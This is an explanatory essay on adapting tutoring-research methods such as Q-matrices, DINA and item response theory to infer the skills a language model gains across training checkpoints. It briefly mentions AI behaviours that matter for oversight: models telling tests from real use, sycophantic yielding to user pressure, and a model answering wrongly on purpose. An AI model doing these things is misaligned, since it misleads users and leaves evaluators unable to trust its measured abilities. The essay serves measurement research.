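# Finding the skills a language model learns during training with methods from educational data mining

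## What tutoring research means by a skill, and how it could apply to a model in training

Educational data mining studies the records students leave when they learn with software, such as which question they saw, what they answered, and whether they asked for a hint. One of its main tasks is to work out what a student knows. Researchers can't observe knowledge directly, so they infer it from right and wrong answers, and they revise their list of skills when the answers don't fit it.

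Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, pose a similar problem. A model picks up many abilities in training without being taught each one, and its developers often discover which ones it has only by testing it afterwards. Methods from tutoring research might show which abilities a model acquires and when. This would be especially useful for abilities that affect human oversight, such as telling tests from real use.

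### Skills, items and the table that links them

Experts who listed the skills for a geometry tutor, a program that sets problems and tracks each student's progress, counted "circle area" as one skill. But students use the formula in two directions. In *Closing the loop*, Liu and Koedinger (2017) looked at the work of 82 tenth-graders and found that 89% of first attempts were right when students had to find the area from the radius, compared with 72% when they had to find the radius from the area. Finding the radius requires a square root, and a student can know the formula without knowing when to take the root, so "circle area" may be two skills.

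In tutoring research, a skill, or "knowledge component", is a unit of knowledge or ability that researchers infer from performance on a set of related questions. Koedinger, Corbett and Perfetti gave the standard definition in 2012, which *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) repeats: "an acquired unit of cognitive function or structure" that shows in performance on related tasks. LearnLab's *Knowledge component*, a reference page from a learning-science centre, includes facts, concepts and principles, and counts a student as "having" one if the student can put it into words or simply behaves as it describes. The second sense is safer for a language model, since a model can recite a rule that it fails to apply.

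An item is one question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. A Q-matrix is a table of zeros and ones that records which skills each item requires. Here are two rival Q-matrices for three invented items, the first with one skill and the second with two:

| Item | One skill: circle area | Two skills: area from radius | Two skills: radius from area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plate has a radius of 10 cm. Find its area. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
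| A plate has an area of 300 cm². Find its radius. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A round pond covers 50 m². Its edge moves out by 1 m. Find the new area. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If circle area is one skill, all three items require it, and a student who can do the first should be able to do the others. If it is two skills, a student can get the first item right and the others wrong because they lack the other skill. Researchers can fit both tables to the log of answers and see which predicts the answers better.

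Answers are noisy, so the prediction has to allow for slips and guesses. A slip is a wrong answer from a student who has every skill the item requires, and a guess is a right answer from a student who lacks at least one. In the tutor that Liu and Koedinger built, both had a probability of 0.2, so a student who has the skill answers correctly 80% of the time and a student without it 20% of the time. One right answer is therefore only weak evidence of the skill, but three in a row are 64 times as likely from a student who has it as from one who does not, provided the student learns nothing in between.

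Students also learn as they practice, which gives researchers a second kind of evidence. A practice opportunity is an occasion when a learner uses a skill and can learn from the result. A learning curve shows how success changes as these opportunities accumulate. *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning* (2025), which looks for skills in students' programs, counts each encounter with code involving a skill as an opportunity and averages the error rate at the first opportunity, the second, and so on. Errors fell steadily for some of the skills it found but stayed high throughout for four others. A flat curve like that could mean that the students are not learning, that the data are too noisy, or that the researchers grouped questions that do not belong together.

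### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the millions for small models and the billions for large ones. Training adjusts the weights, usually in several stages:

- In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and every error nudges the weights towards a better prediction.
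- In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example requests together with good answers, and train the model to reproduce those answers.
- In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two answers to the same request. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

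Developers vary the order and the mix, and some add a "mid-training" stage on more carefully chosen text after pretraining. Everything after these early stages is called post-training.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Some developers publish long series of them. *Logic Before Language* (2026) gives Pythia and OLMo as examples and says that such series let researchers follow how abilities develop during pretraining, whereas previously they could evaluate only the final model.

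A search for skills may need to continue into post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's pressure, item by item through training. Some models were already very sycophantic during pretraining, but pretraining checkpoints gave little indication of which items would trigger sycophancy in the finished model. On a scale from 0 (no information beyond the model's answers without pressure) to 1 (the final pattern itself), these checkpoints never scored above 0.15 in three lines of models. The final pattern of which items triggered sycophancy formed in post-training. Tutoring methods infer skills from this kind of pattern, so checkpoints from pretraining alone could give a misleading picture of the finished model.

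### Why loss and average scores are not enough

Developers already track training with two kinds of number. One is loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. Loss usually falls smoothly, partly because it is an average. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small logical tasks, some frequent and some rare. Loss on each task dropped quite suddenly, at a different time for each one, while the weighted average fell over a stretch 22.6 times as wide as the typical single drop. A smooth loss curve can therefore come from a long series of sudden gains, and it does not show what those gains were.

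Tracking the loss on individual answers can reveal some skills but miss others. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the digits of its answers by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the position of the digit (units, tens and so on) fairly well, but none isolated carrying, since no more than about half of the digits in any group involved a carry. When the researchers also separated the loss changes by the direction in which the weights were moving, they found a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry.

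Loss can still help date a skill. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments that withheld the training targets for a chosen skill and returned them at different points in training. Models that got the targets back early acquired the skill when their background loss reached a particular level, with a median difference of at most 0.04 nats (the unit of loss). So if researchers already know which skill they are looking for and have measured its level once, they may be able to use loss to estimate roughly when the skill will appear, but they need another way to find the skill itself.

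The other number is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of items that a model gets right. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. When a model's score on it stalls, the cause could be weak arithmetic, multi-step planning or understanding of the text, and the score is the same in each case.

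Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated thousands of models' mastery of 100 skills on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared 81 base models with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Average mastery was more than 0.01 higher in the instruction-tuned versions on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. Most of these differences were slight, and only 14 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 100 skills at once. Three of the 14 were losses, none larger than 0.06.

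A more basic problem is that an average depends on which items are in the pool. About 60% of the items that Arda and colleagues used came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so a plain average would mostly reflect performance on that benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard added only one skill to those that three of the other benchmarks already covered.

### Checkpoints as test-takers

The proposal is to give every checkpoint the same items, record which answers are right, and infer the skills from the pattern. Suppose 50 checkpoints each answer 20 questions that ask for a circle's area and 20 that ask for its radius. If the model learns circle area as one skill, accuracy on both sets should rise at about the same time. If the first set improves around the fifteenth checkpoint and the second around the thirtieth, the model can find areas but not radii for about 15 checkpoints, and a Q-matrix with two skills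 will fit the answers better than a Q-matrix with one.

This suggests two separate skills but doesn't prove it, because the radius questions may just be harder uses of one skill, and learners tend to manage easy questions before hard ones. Other training runs would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model trained on different text learned to find the radius first, a difference in difficulty could not easily explain both orders.

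It's also not obvious what should count as the student. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) treated each trained model as a separate "individual" and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the pretraining text. This is convenient because most diagnostic methods are designed for many independent test-takers, but neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same network. The alternative is to treat the whole run as one student who takes the test repeatedly. Methods for repeated tests exist for human students. *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) describes one that jointly estimates an unknown Q-matrix and each student's mastery over time.

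The analogy between students and models is weakest for practice opportunities. A tutor logs each one, but nobody labels which of the billions or trillions of tokens in pretraining give practice with square roots, so researchers have to use the amount of training as a proxy for the amount of practice. However, models are easier to test than students, because a checkpoint can answer thousands of items without learning from any of them.

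### What researchers have tried so far

These tools are decades old. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, trace the item-by-skill table, or Q-matrix, to Kikumi Tatsuoka's 1983 work on diagnosing students' misconceptions. They argue that schools rarely use models that depend on a Q-matrix mainly because building one by hand takes so much labour. In the 1990s, Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that a student has mastered each skill and updates it after every answer. *Learning Factors Analysis* (Cen, Koedinger and Junker, 2006) added a partly automatic search through alternative lists of skills. A few years later, *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery* used a learning program called SimStudent to find the skills that human students need. This is roughly the reverse of using methods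 developed for human students to find the skills a language model learns.

Researchers have since applied several of these tools to finished language models. Most use a cognitive diagnosis model, a statistical model that uses a test-taker's answers and a Q-matrix to infer which skills the test-taker has mastered. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) applies one to financial language models with a Q-matrix written by experts, and *Beyond Scores* (2026) also evaluates models by fine-grained abilities. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) covers 2,765 models and 903 hard mathematics problems. It starts with a Q-matrix based on similarities in the wording of the problems and solutions, then corrects it using the models' answers. The study by Arda and colleagues is larger, with 3,811 models and 9,523 items.

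Most work on checkpoints has used different methods from tutoring research. Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked 91 hand-made tasks through pretraining, with about 20 checkpoints per model, and found that different models learn them in a similar order. Because the researchers chose the tasks in advance, they could not discover skills they had not thought to test. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) came closer to the tutoring methods. They took between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six models and scored them with item response theory, which places test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on a common scale. This gives one ability score per benchmark rather than a list of skills. Versions that measured ability on several dimensions gave worse results.

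This last finding may not carry over to named skills. Arda and colleagues compared their method with one whose dimensions have no link to named skills. When they retrained the second method, its ability estimates showed essentially no correlation from one run to the next, and at most 0.43 after they rotated the runs into alignment. With a fixed Q-matrix, the correlation was 0.96.

Two of the studies of loss discovered something like skills from training, without a predefined list. Kangaslahti and colleagues studied a model with 40 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and found groups of examples that shared a grammatical pattern. Minniti and colleagues recovered 13 candidate units from the checkpoints of a small network that turns numerals into English number names, and they note that they have not tested the method on large language models. Both approaches use loss and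 changes in the weights, so they require far more access to the model than a method that uses only a table of right and wrong answers.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full skill search over a language model's checkpoints. Such a search would start from the answers, estimate the Q-matrix, and split or merge skills where that fits the data better. The reason is probably not a lack of suitable data, since Hofmann and colleagues alone collected more than 13 million scored answers from their checkpoints, and the search would start from a table much like theirs.

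## Estimating which skills a checkpoint has mastered from its answers

Diagnosis begins with a table that has one row for each checkpoint and one column for each item. Each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Researchers must first decide how to score the answers and which checkpoints to test, because a poor choice can hide a skill the model has or make it appear to have one it lacks.

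### Filling in the table

Early checkpoints are the hardest to score. If researchers ask for a written answer and check whether it matches the correct one (exact match), a checkpoint can fail just because it hasn't learned that a question calls for an answer. It may respond to a geometry problem by writing another one. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, notes that written tasks such as mathematics and coding tend to give less useful information early in training, and gives this as one reason to use multiple choice.

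*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares two common ways to score multiple-choice questions. In lettered scoring, the prompt labels the options A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. In cloze scoring, researchers attach each option to the question separately and compare the probabilities the model gives to the options' text. Cloze scoring suits early checkpoints better, since it requires only the next-token prediction that pretraining teaches. Under lettered scoring, a checkpoint that can't yet connect a letter with an option will score near chance on everything, and when the model learns to make that connection, many unrelated skills will seem to appear together. But cloze scoring requires researchers to decide how to adjust for the length of the options, and an option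 like "none of the above" means nothing when the model can't see the others.

Question format also affects the scores of finished models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning puzzles, including questions that asked for an action that can never become possible. The models got 3% of these questions right when they had to write the answer, and about 66% when they could choose from four options, where guessing would give 25%. They therefore seem to lack the skill if judged by their written answers, but often to have it if judged by multiple choice.

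Researchers can record the probability that the model gives to the correct option instead of scoring each answer as 1 or 0. This shows progress that 1-or-0 scores don't, such as a rise from 5% to 30% on an item that the model still gets wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of data.

If the model picks its words partly at random, the number of answers sampled per item also matters. Huang and colleagues took one answer per item, while *From Scores to Skills*, the study of financial models, averaged ten. When a model has an even chance of getting an item right, even an average of ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. One answer per item may be enough if each skill has many items, because the errors partly cancel out.

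If a model learns several skills between two consecutive checkpoints, the table cannot show which came first, and a model can change a lot in that interval. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence the second time it appears. The advantage was 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint in the series. The smallest model partly lost its internal mechanism for copying later in training, so researchers also need to test late checkpoints rather than assume that a skill lasts.

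Scores also fluctuate between closely spaced checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that averaging over neighbouring checkpoints made comparisons between small models 2.4% more accurate at predicting which larger model would do better. In a skill search, however, averaging also blurs the point at which a skill appears.

### One ability: item response theory

The simplest way to go beyond counting right answers is item response theory. In its common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is:

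P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% if the item's discrimination is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

Researchers estimate all these numbers together by searching for the values that make the observed table most probable. Items with low discrimination then count for less in the ability estimate, which is useful because Hofmann and colleagues found that many of these items had the wrong answer marked as correct.

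A single estimate of overall ability can't show which skills a checkpoint has. A checkpoint that can find areas but not radii would get a middling score, and so would one with the reverse skills.

### Several skills: the DINA model

The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") is one of the simplest cognitive diagnosis models. It gives each test-taker a mastery profile, a list of 1s and 0s with one entry per skill. Let η be 1 if the test-taker has every skill that the Q-matrix lists for the item and 0 if at least one is missing. With slip probability s and guess probability g for the item, the chance of success is:

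P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

So the chance of a correct answer is 1 − s for a test-taker with all the required skills and g for everyone else. Someone with two of three required skills is no more likely to answer correctly than someone with none.

Take the three circle items from earlier: the first asks for an area, the second asks for a radius, and the pond problem requires both skills. Suppose that the slip probability is 0.1 for the first two items and 0.2 for the pond, and that the guess probability is 0.2 for the first two and 0.05 for the pond. A checkpoint gets the first item right, the second wrong and the pond right. These answers seem to conflict, since the pond problem requires the skill that the second item tests. There are four possible profiles:

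| Skills mastered | Area item right | Radius item wrong | Pond item right | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 6.8% |
| Area only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 30.8% |
| Radius only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.9% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 61.5% |

If all four profiles were equally likely beforehand, the checkpoint most probably has both skills and slipped on the radius item. The answer to the pond problem is hard to guess, so getting it right is strong evidence.

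If the pond problem were multiple choice with four options, its guess probability would rise to 0.25. The product for "area only" would become 0.18, while the product for "both" would stay at 0.072. The most likely diagnosis would then be that the checkpoint can find areas but not radii, even though its answers are the same. The format of the items can therefore change the diagnosis, and three items are too few to be confident in it.

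In practice researchers don't know the slip and guess probabilities either. They can start with rough values, estimate each test-taker's likely profile, use those profiles to improve the values, and repeat until the values barely change. The computation grows quickly with the number of skills, because 2 skills allow 4 profiles but 28 skills allow more than 268 million. Liu and colleagues used 28 skills in their study of mathematics problems and avoided summing over all the profiles by estimating one best profile for each model.

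### Partial mastery: the neural cognitive diagnosis model

A checkpoint halfway through learning a skill doesn't fit the DINA model well, since the model allows only mastery or its absence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, proposed a more flexible model, in which mastery of each skill can take any value between 0 and 1. For each skill k, it first computes:

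x_k = q_k × (h_k − d_k) × a

In this formula q_k is the item's entry in the Q-matrix, h_k is the test-taker's mastery of the skill, d_k is the difficulty of the skill in this item, and a is the item's discrimination. Skills that the item doesn't require drop out, because their q_k is 0. A small neural network then turns the remaining values into a probability of success:

y = φ(W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

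The W and b terms are weights that the network learns from the table of answers, and φ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This relaxes the "and" rule as well as the all-or-nothing profile. Researchers don't have to decide in advance whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, because the network learns how skills combine. The one remaining restriction is that the W weights can't be negative, so higher mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in almost all circumstances, though it would fail for a model that answers wrongly on purpose.

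The network needs more data than DINA because it has many more weights to learn than DINA's two numbers per item. Arda and colleagues used a version of it with data from thousands of models, but a search over checkpoints would usually have far fewer.

### Why one training run is a poor sample

A single training run supplies few test-takers, because each checkpoint counts as one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that even 100 people are usually too few for item response theory in human testing. The training runs they studied had 6 to 30 checkpoints each.

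The checkpoints also come in a fixed order. Suppose a model learns to find areas first and radii later, and forgets neither. Then no checkpoint can find radii but not areas, so a Q-matrix in which radius items require only the radius skill makes the same predictions as one in which they require both skills. Adding more checkpoints from that run cannot distinguish the two matrices.

Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to make the same mistakes. If one misreads a question, the next ten may misread it the same way, and a method designed for independent students would count this as eleven pieces of evidence. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) gives each student a new DINA profile at each point in time, so it doesn't treat repeated tests as separate people. That would suit a training run, but researchers would still need many runs to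 learn which items are hard.

Checkpoints from a single training run lack some combinations of skills, so researchers usually estimate the item properties from the answers of many other models, a step called calibration. These models can differ in their strengths and may therefore include the missing combinations. Researchers then keep the item properties fixed and score each checkpoint separately.

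Hofmann and colleagues did this for their six pretraining runs. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, starts with a two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks, calibrated on 102 other language models. It then gives each checkpoint the items that are most informative at its current level: harder ones after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. The researchers compared this with two simpler methods that pick items at random. They measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability, and how much scores jumped between checkpoints. Lower is better for both:

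| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Jumpiness, 10 items | Jumpiness, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Selected items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, the scores are steadier because of how the items are selected, not because the method estimates ability instead of accuracy. The method scores each checkpoint separately, so its smoother curves don't come from combining neighbouring checkpoints. It also showed progress that accuracy missed. In the last 30% of one run, estimated ability kept rising while accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, wavered around the same level.

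Selecting items this way leaves gaps in the table for a skill search, because different checkpoints answer different items. The search could still use the calibration step and give every checkpoint all the items.

Truong and colleagues tried to calibrate with fewer models by using answer probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. In a simulation of the simplest item response model, 2 test-takers were enough to recover the items' difficulty almost perfectly, compared with at least 64 using only right and wrong answers. But the simulated probabilities were the true chances of success with a tiny amount of noise added, and real ones are likely to be noisier.

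Their test on real models was much larger, with 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. The checkpoints came from models trained on 25 mixtures of text. The researchers wanted to predict from small models which mixtures would produce the best model with a billion parameters. They calibrated the questions on five mixtures, then scored checkpoints from the other 20 with only 50 questions per benchmark. The method did better than the alternatives on four benchmarks and matched the best alternative on three. On the other three, including HellaSwag, it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions too similar in difficulty to distinguish the models. HellaSwag worked well for Hofmann and colleagues, whose models were larger, so the range of models may matter as much as the benchmark.

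Calibrating on other models has limits. Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not hold under another. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item that no calibration model can solve gets the same maximum difficulty, so these items can't separate stronger models. Similarly, items that every calibration model solves may not separate early checkpoints, which are weaker than almost any finished model.

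### Skill profiles of finished models

Fluid Benchmarking still gives one ability per benchmark. Two studies of finished models show what happens when researchers try to estimate dozens of skills.

*From Scores to Skills* covered 30 models and 70 financial concepts, such as leases and deferred tax. For each concept, experts wrote three questions based on the Chinese accountancy exam. The researchers then fitted a small set of hidden factors to both the models' answers and the experts' Q-matrix, and used these factors to estimate each model's mastery of each concept. They counted a concept as mastered if the estimate was above 0.9.

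Models with higher accuracy did not always master more concepts. GLM4 mastered the most, 40 of 70, with 63% of its answers correct, while one version of Doubao answered 84% correctly but mastered only 34. The study presents such differences as specialisation that average scores hide. That is possible, but it would require an unusual pattern of answers. If GLM4 had answered every question on its 40 concepts correctly, it could have got only about 14% of the remaining questions right. Each concept had only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the estimation method.

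The study's main check doesn't settle whether the method finds real skills. The method reproduced 94% of the answers, compared with 71% for a neural diagnosis model, but the researchers tested it on the same answers they had used to fit it. A sufficiently flexible method could reproduce every answer without finding any real skill.

*Beyond Scores* had more items per skill and tested its predictions on new items. It used a neural diagnosis model to estimate 35 mathematical abilities in 41 models from their answers to questions in three benchmarks. Language models proposed the Q-matrix, and experts checked a sample of it. For 18 of the abilities, the estimate correlated strongly with accuracy on the matching items in at least two benchmarks. The weak correlations were mostly for abilities with fewer than ten items, which is a warning against relying on so few. The comparison is only a modest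 test of the method, because the estimates and the accuracy scores came from the same answers.

A better test is whether two benchmarks yield similar ability estimates for the same model. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 had correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. But a model that is good at mathematics in general will do well on both algebra and geometry in every benchmark, so the correlations could be high even if algebra and geometry weren't separate abilities. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that a model's algebra estimate from one benchmark predicts its algebra estimate from another better than it predicts its geometry estimate from that other benchmark.

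The study also predicted answers to items it had held back. It measured these predictions by AUC, the chance that an item the model got right receives a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark, compared with 0.50 for a prediction based on the model's overall accuracy. This baseline is weak because it gives every item the same probability, so its AUC has to be 0.50. A tougher baseline would use the average difficulty of similar items, without any skill profile for the individual model.

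### How many skills the data support

Both of those studies chose their list of skills in advance. Huang and colleagues instead asked how many abilities they needed to explain the answers. They tested 11 models on 1,040 planning items of eight types, under up to three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and working with notes in files. They counted each model under each condition as a separate test-taker, for a total of about 30.

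They fitted versions with one to four abilities and combined the abilities in two ways. In the first, the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In the second, each ability gives its own chance of success and the model multiplies these chances, so one weak ability is enough to cause failure.

More abilities nearly always fit the existing answers better, so the researchers needed a penalty for complexity or a test on fresh data. They used both. For the fresh data they hid a fifth of the answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. For the penalty they used two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which start from how badly a version fits. AIC adds 2 for every parameter, and BIC adds the natural logarithm of n, the number of observations. Lower is better in the last three columns:

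| Abilities | Combination | Parameters | Error on hidden answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,089 | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Added | 2,178 | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | Multiplied | 2,178 | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Multiplied | 3,267 | 0.321 | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Multiplied | 4,356 | 0.319 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues chose the version with two abilities that multiply. It has the lowest AIC and BIC, and most of the drop in error comes from going from one ability to two.

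The BIC result, however, depends on the sample size n. The gap between the AIC and BIC columns implies that the researchers set n to 9, although they had about 30 test-takers and some 30,000 answers. With n at 10 or above, BIC would favour a single ability. The error on hidden answers is better evidence, and it supports more than one ability. That error kept falling slightly with three and four abilities, so the choice of two is partly a preference for a simpler model.

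Another problem is that the versions in which abilities add up give both abilities equal weight in every item, so each item depends only on their sum. This makes the version with two added abilities almost the same as the version with one, so it could hardly have done much better. A fair comparison would use a version in which some items depend more on the first ability and others on the second. Without that comparison, the study can't show that strength in one ability fails to make up for weakness in the other.

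Another check makes it less plausible that a single ability explains the answers. The researchers shuffled the right and wrong answers 1,000 times while keeping every test-taker's total and every item's total the same. This preserves overall ability and difficulty but removes any other pattern. The version with two abilities fitted the real answers better than it fitted any of the shuffled sets.

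Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers the immediate effects of actions, and the second structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable at all. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly better at the second. To test whether the second label fits, the researchers gave one model a correct list of everything reachable in each puzzle. The model's estimated second ability rose, while the first showed no clear change. An irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. But the gain was mostly on one of the three question types that define the second ability. Accuracy on reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, while accuracy on impossible actions rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Accuracy on landmarks, the facts that every successful plan must pass through, fell from 53.8% to 52.3%. Because the list affected the three question types so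 differently, structural enumeration may be more than one skill.

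## Building and correcting the table that links questions to skills

A wrong entry in the Q-matrix can distort the diagnosis of every checkpoint. Suppose an expert marks the earlier pond problem as requiring only the area skill. A checkpoint that can find areas but not radii will usually fail the problem, and the diagnosis model will count each failure as evidence that the checkpoint can't find areas.

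Researchers can fill in the table in four main ways, and many studies combine two of them:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | The items, and knowledge of how people solve them | Named skills, often several per item | Experts miss steps they find easy, disagree with each other and need a lot of time |
| Labelling by a language model | The text of each item and a prompt | Named skills for each item | One skill gets several names, or a keyword triggers the wrong label |
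| Clustering | A measure of how similar the items are | Groups of items, usually with one skill per item | Items that look alike may require different skills |
| Estimation from answers | The record of right and wrong answers | Groups of items without names | Several tables may fit equally well, and chance patterns may look like skills |

### Experts, labels and clusters

Experts often build a table by solving the problems aloud while someone notes each step, which is slow. *KCluster* (Wei, Carvalho and Stamper, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of the 4,639 datasets in DataShop, a large archive of student records, have no skill list beyond the automatic defaults. Experts also overlook skills they use without thinking. *KCluster* describes a case in which beginners in algebra did worse on problems written in symbols than on story problems, and researchers concluded that reading the symbols was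 a separate skill. An expert's table may also be wrong for a language model, because experts know how people solve an item and a model may solve it differently.

Labelling with a language model is much faster, but it tends to produce too many skills. Wei and colleagues asked Phi-2, a small language model, to name the concept behind each of 10,701 school questions. It produced 549 names for questions that experts had labelled with 99 skills. In a university course on e-learning, it split one of the experts' skills into four, three of which were "redundancy", "redundancy principle" and "the redundancy principle".

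Labels also depend on whether the labelling model is given the worked solution. Arda and colleagues had a model label 2,470 mathematics and science items both with and without it. The two sets of labels had an overlap of 0.37, on a scale where 1 means the same words, compared with 0.73 for two runs that both used only the question. A second model that compared the labels showed no overall preference for either set.

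KCluster reduces duplicates by grouping the questions before naming the groups. For each pair of questions, it measures how much putting one just before the other raises the probability that Phi-2 assigns to the second, and averages this over both orders. Questions that make each other more probable end up in the same group, and each group takes its name from its most central question. This gave 198 skills on the school questions.

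Wei and colleagues then used several tables to predict students' answers to questions they had held back from two runs of the e-learning course. The numbers are root mean square errors, so lower is better:

| Table | 2022 course (39 students) | 2023 course (41 students) |
|---|---|---|
| One skill for everything | 0.4264 | 0.4141 |
| Phi-2's labels | 0.4295 | 0.4111 |
| Best expert table | 0.4236 | 0.4088 |
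| KCluster | 0.4227 | 0.4071 |

KCluster did best in both years, but even a table with a single skill was less than 2% worse. The researchers report that KCluster's improvement over the experts is statistically significant, but their test treats 50 random splits of the same students' answers as independent, so it probably overstates the evidence.

KCluster also split a skill defined by experts, "apply evidence", on which students had seemed to make no progress, into four narrower skills. Errors on two of these fell close to zero after four practice opportunities. The result is promising, but the researchers looked for improvements in 14 such skills and highlight only this one.

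### Finding skills from answers alone

Knowledge tracing updates the estimated mastery of a skill after every answer, normally using a table that someone has supplied. Khajah's version, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, learns which skill each problem belongs to while estimating each skill's slip, guess, learning and forgetting probabilities. It relies on the idea that practice on one problem should improve performance on others that use the same skill.

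Khajah first tried this on simulated students, for whom the true table was known. When the students practised one skill at a time and the method used only their answers, the groups it found were about as accurate as the true groups would be with 60% to 70% of the problems reassigned at random. Adding features that stood in for the problems' text, and a hint that problems on the same skill came in blocks, cut this figure to 12% in a test with 25 skills. But the hint made the groups less accurate when the students alternated between skills.

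The method looked better on real data from 22 students solving equations. With the text of the equations, it predicted answers about as well as a table with 114 expert skills, although it used only 15. The experts may have drawn too many distinctions, but a table can also predict well and still give the wrong list of skills. In another of Khajah's simulations, the method predicted answers almost as well as the true table did, even though it merged skills that were separate.

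This approach would be hard to use on checkpoints, which don't learn from the items they answer. Researchers could instead look for items on which the model improves at the same checkpoints, but a model may learn several unrelated skills at about the same time.

### When different tables fit equally well

Sometimes no amount of data can show which table is right. Suppose every item in a test requires both the area skill and the radius skill. Under the DINA model, a checkpoint with only one of these skills has the same chance of guessing each item correctly as a checkpoint with neither. The test can't distinguish these checkpoints, so a table with a single skill called "circles" would fit exactly as well as the table with two.

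Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. A test identifies its skills if only one table, one set of slip and guess probabilities and one mix of mastery profiles could have produced the pattern of answers. (Changing the order of the columns doesn't count as a different table.) Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out what the DINA model needs when the table is known:

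- For each skill, at least one item requires that skill and no other.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After researchers set aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table.

Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, proved that the same three conditions also make the table itself identifiable. Both results assume that test-takers with the required skills are more likely to succeed than those without them, and that every possible mastery profile occurs.

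The three circle items from earlier fail the second condition, since each skill is needed for only two of them. The smallest test of two skills that meets all three conditions has five items, such as two area questions, two radius questions and the pond problem.

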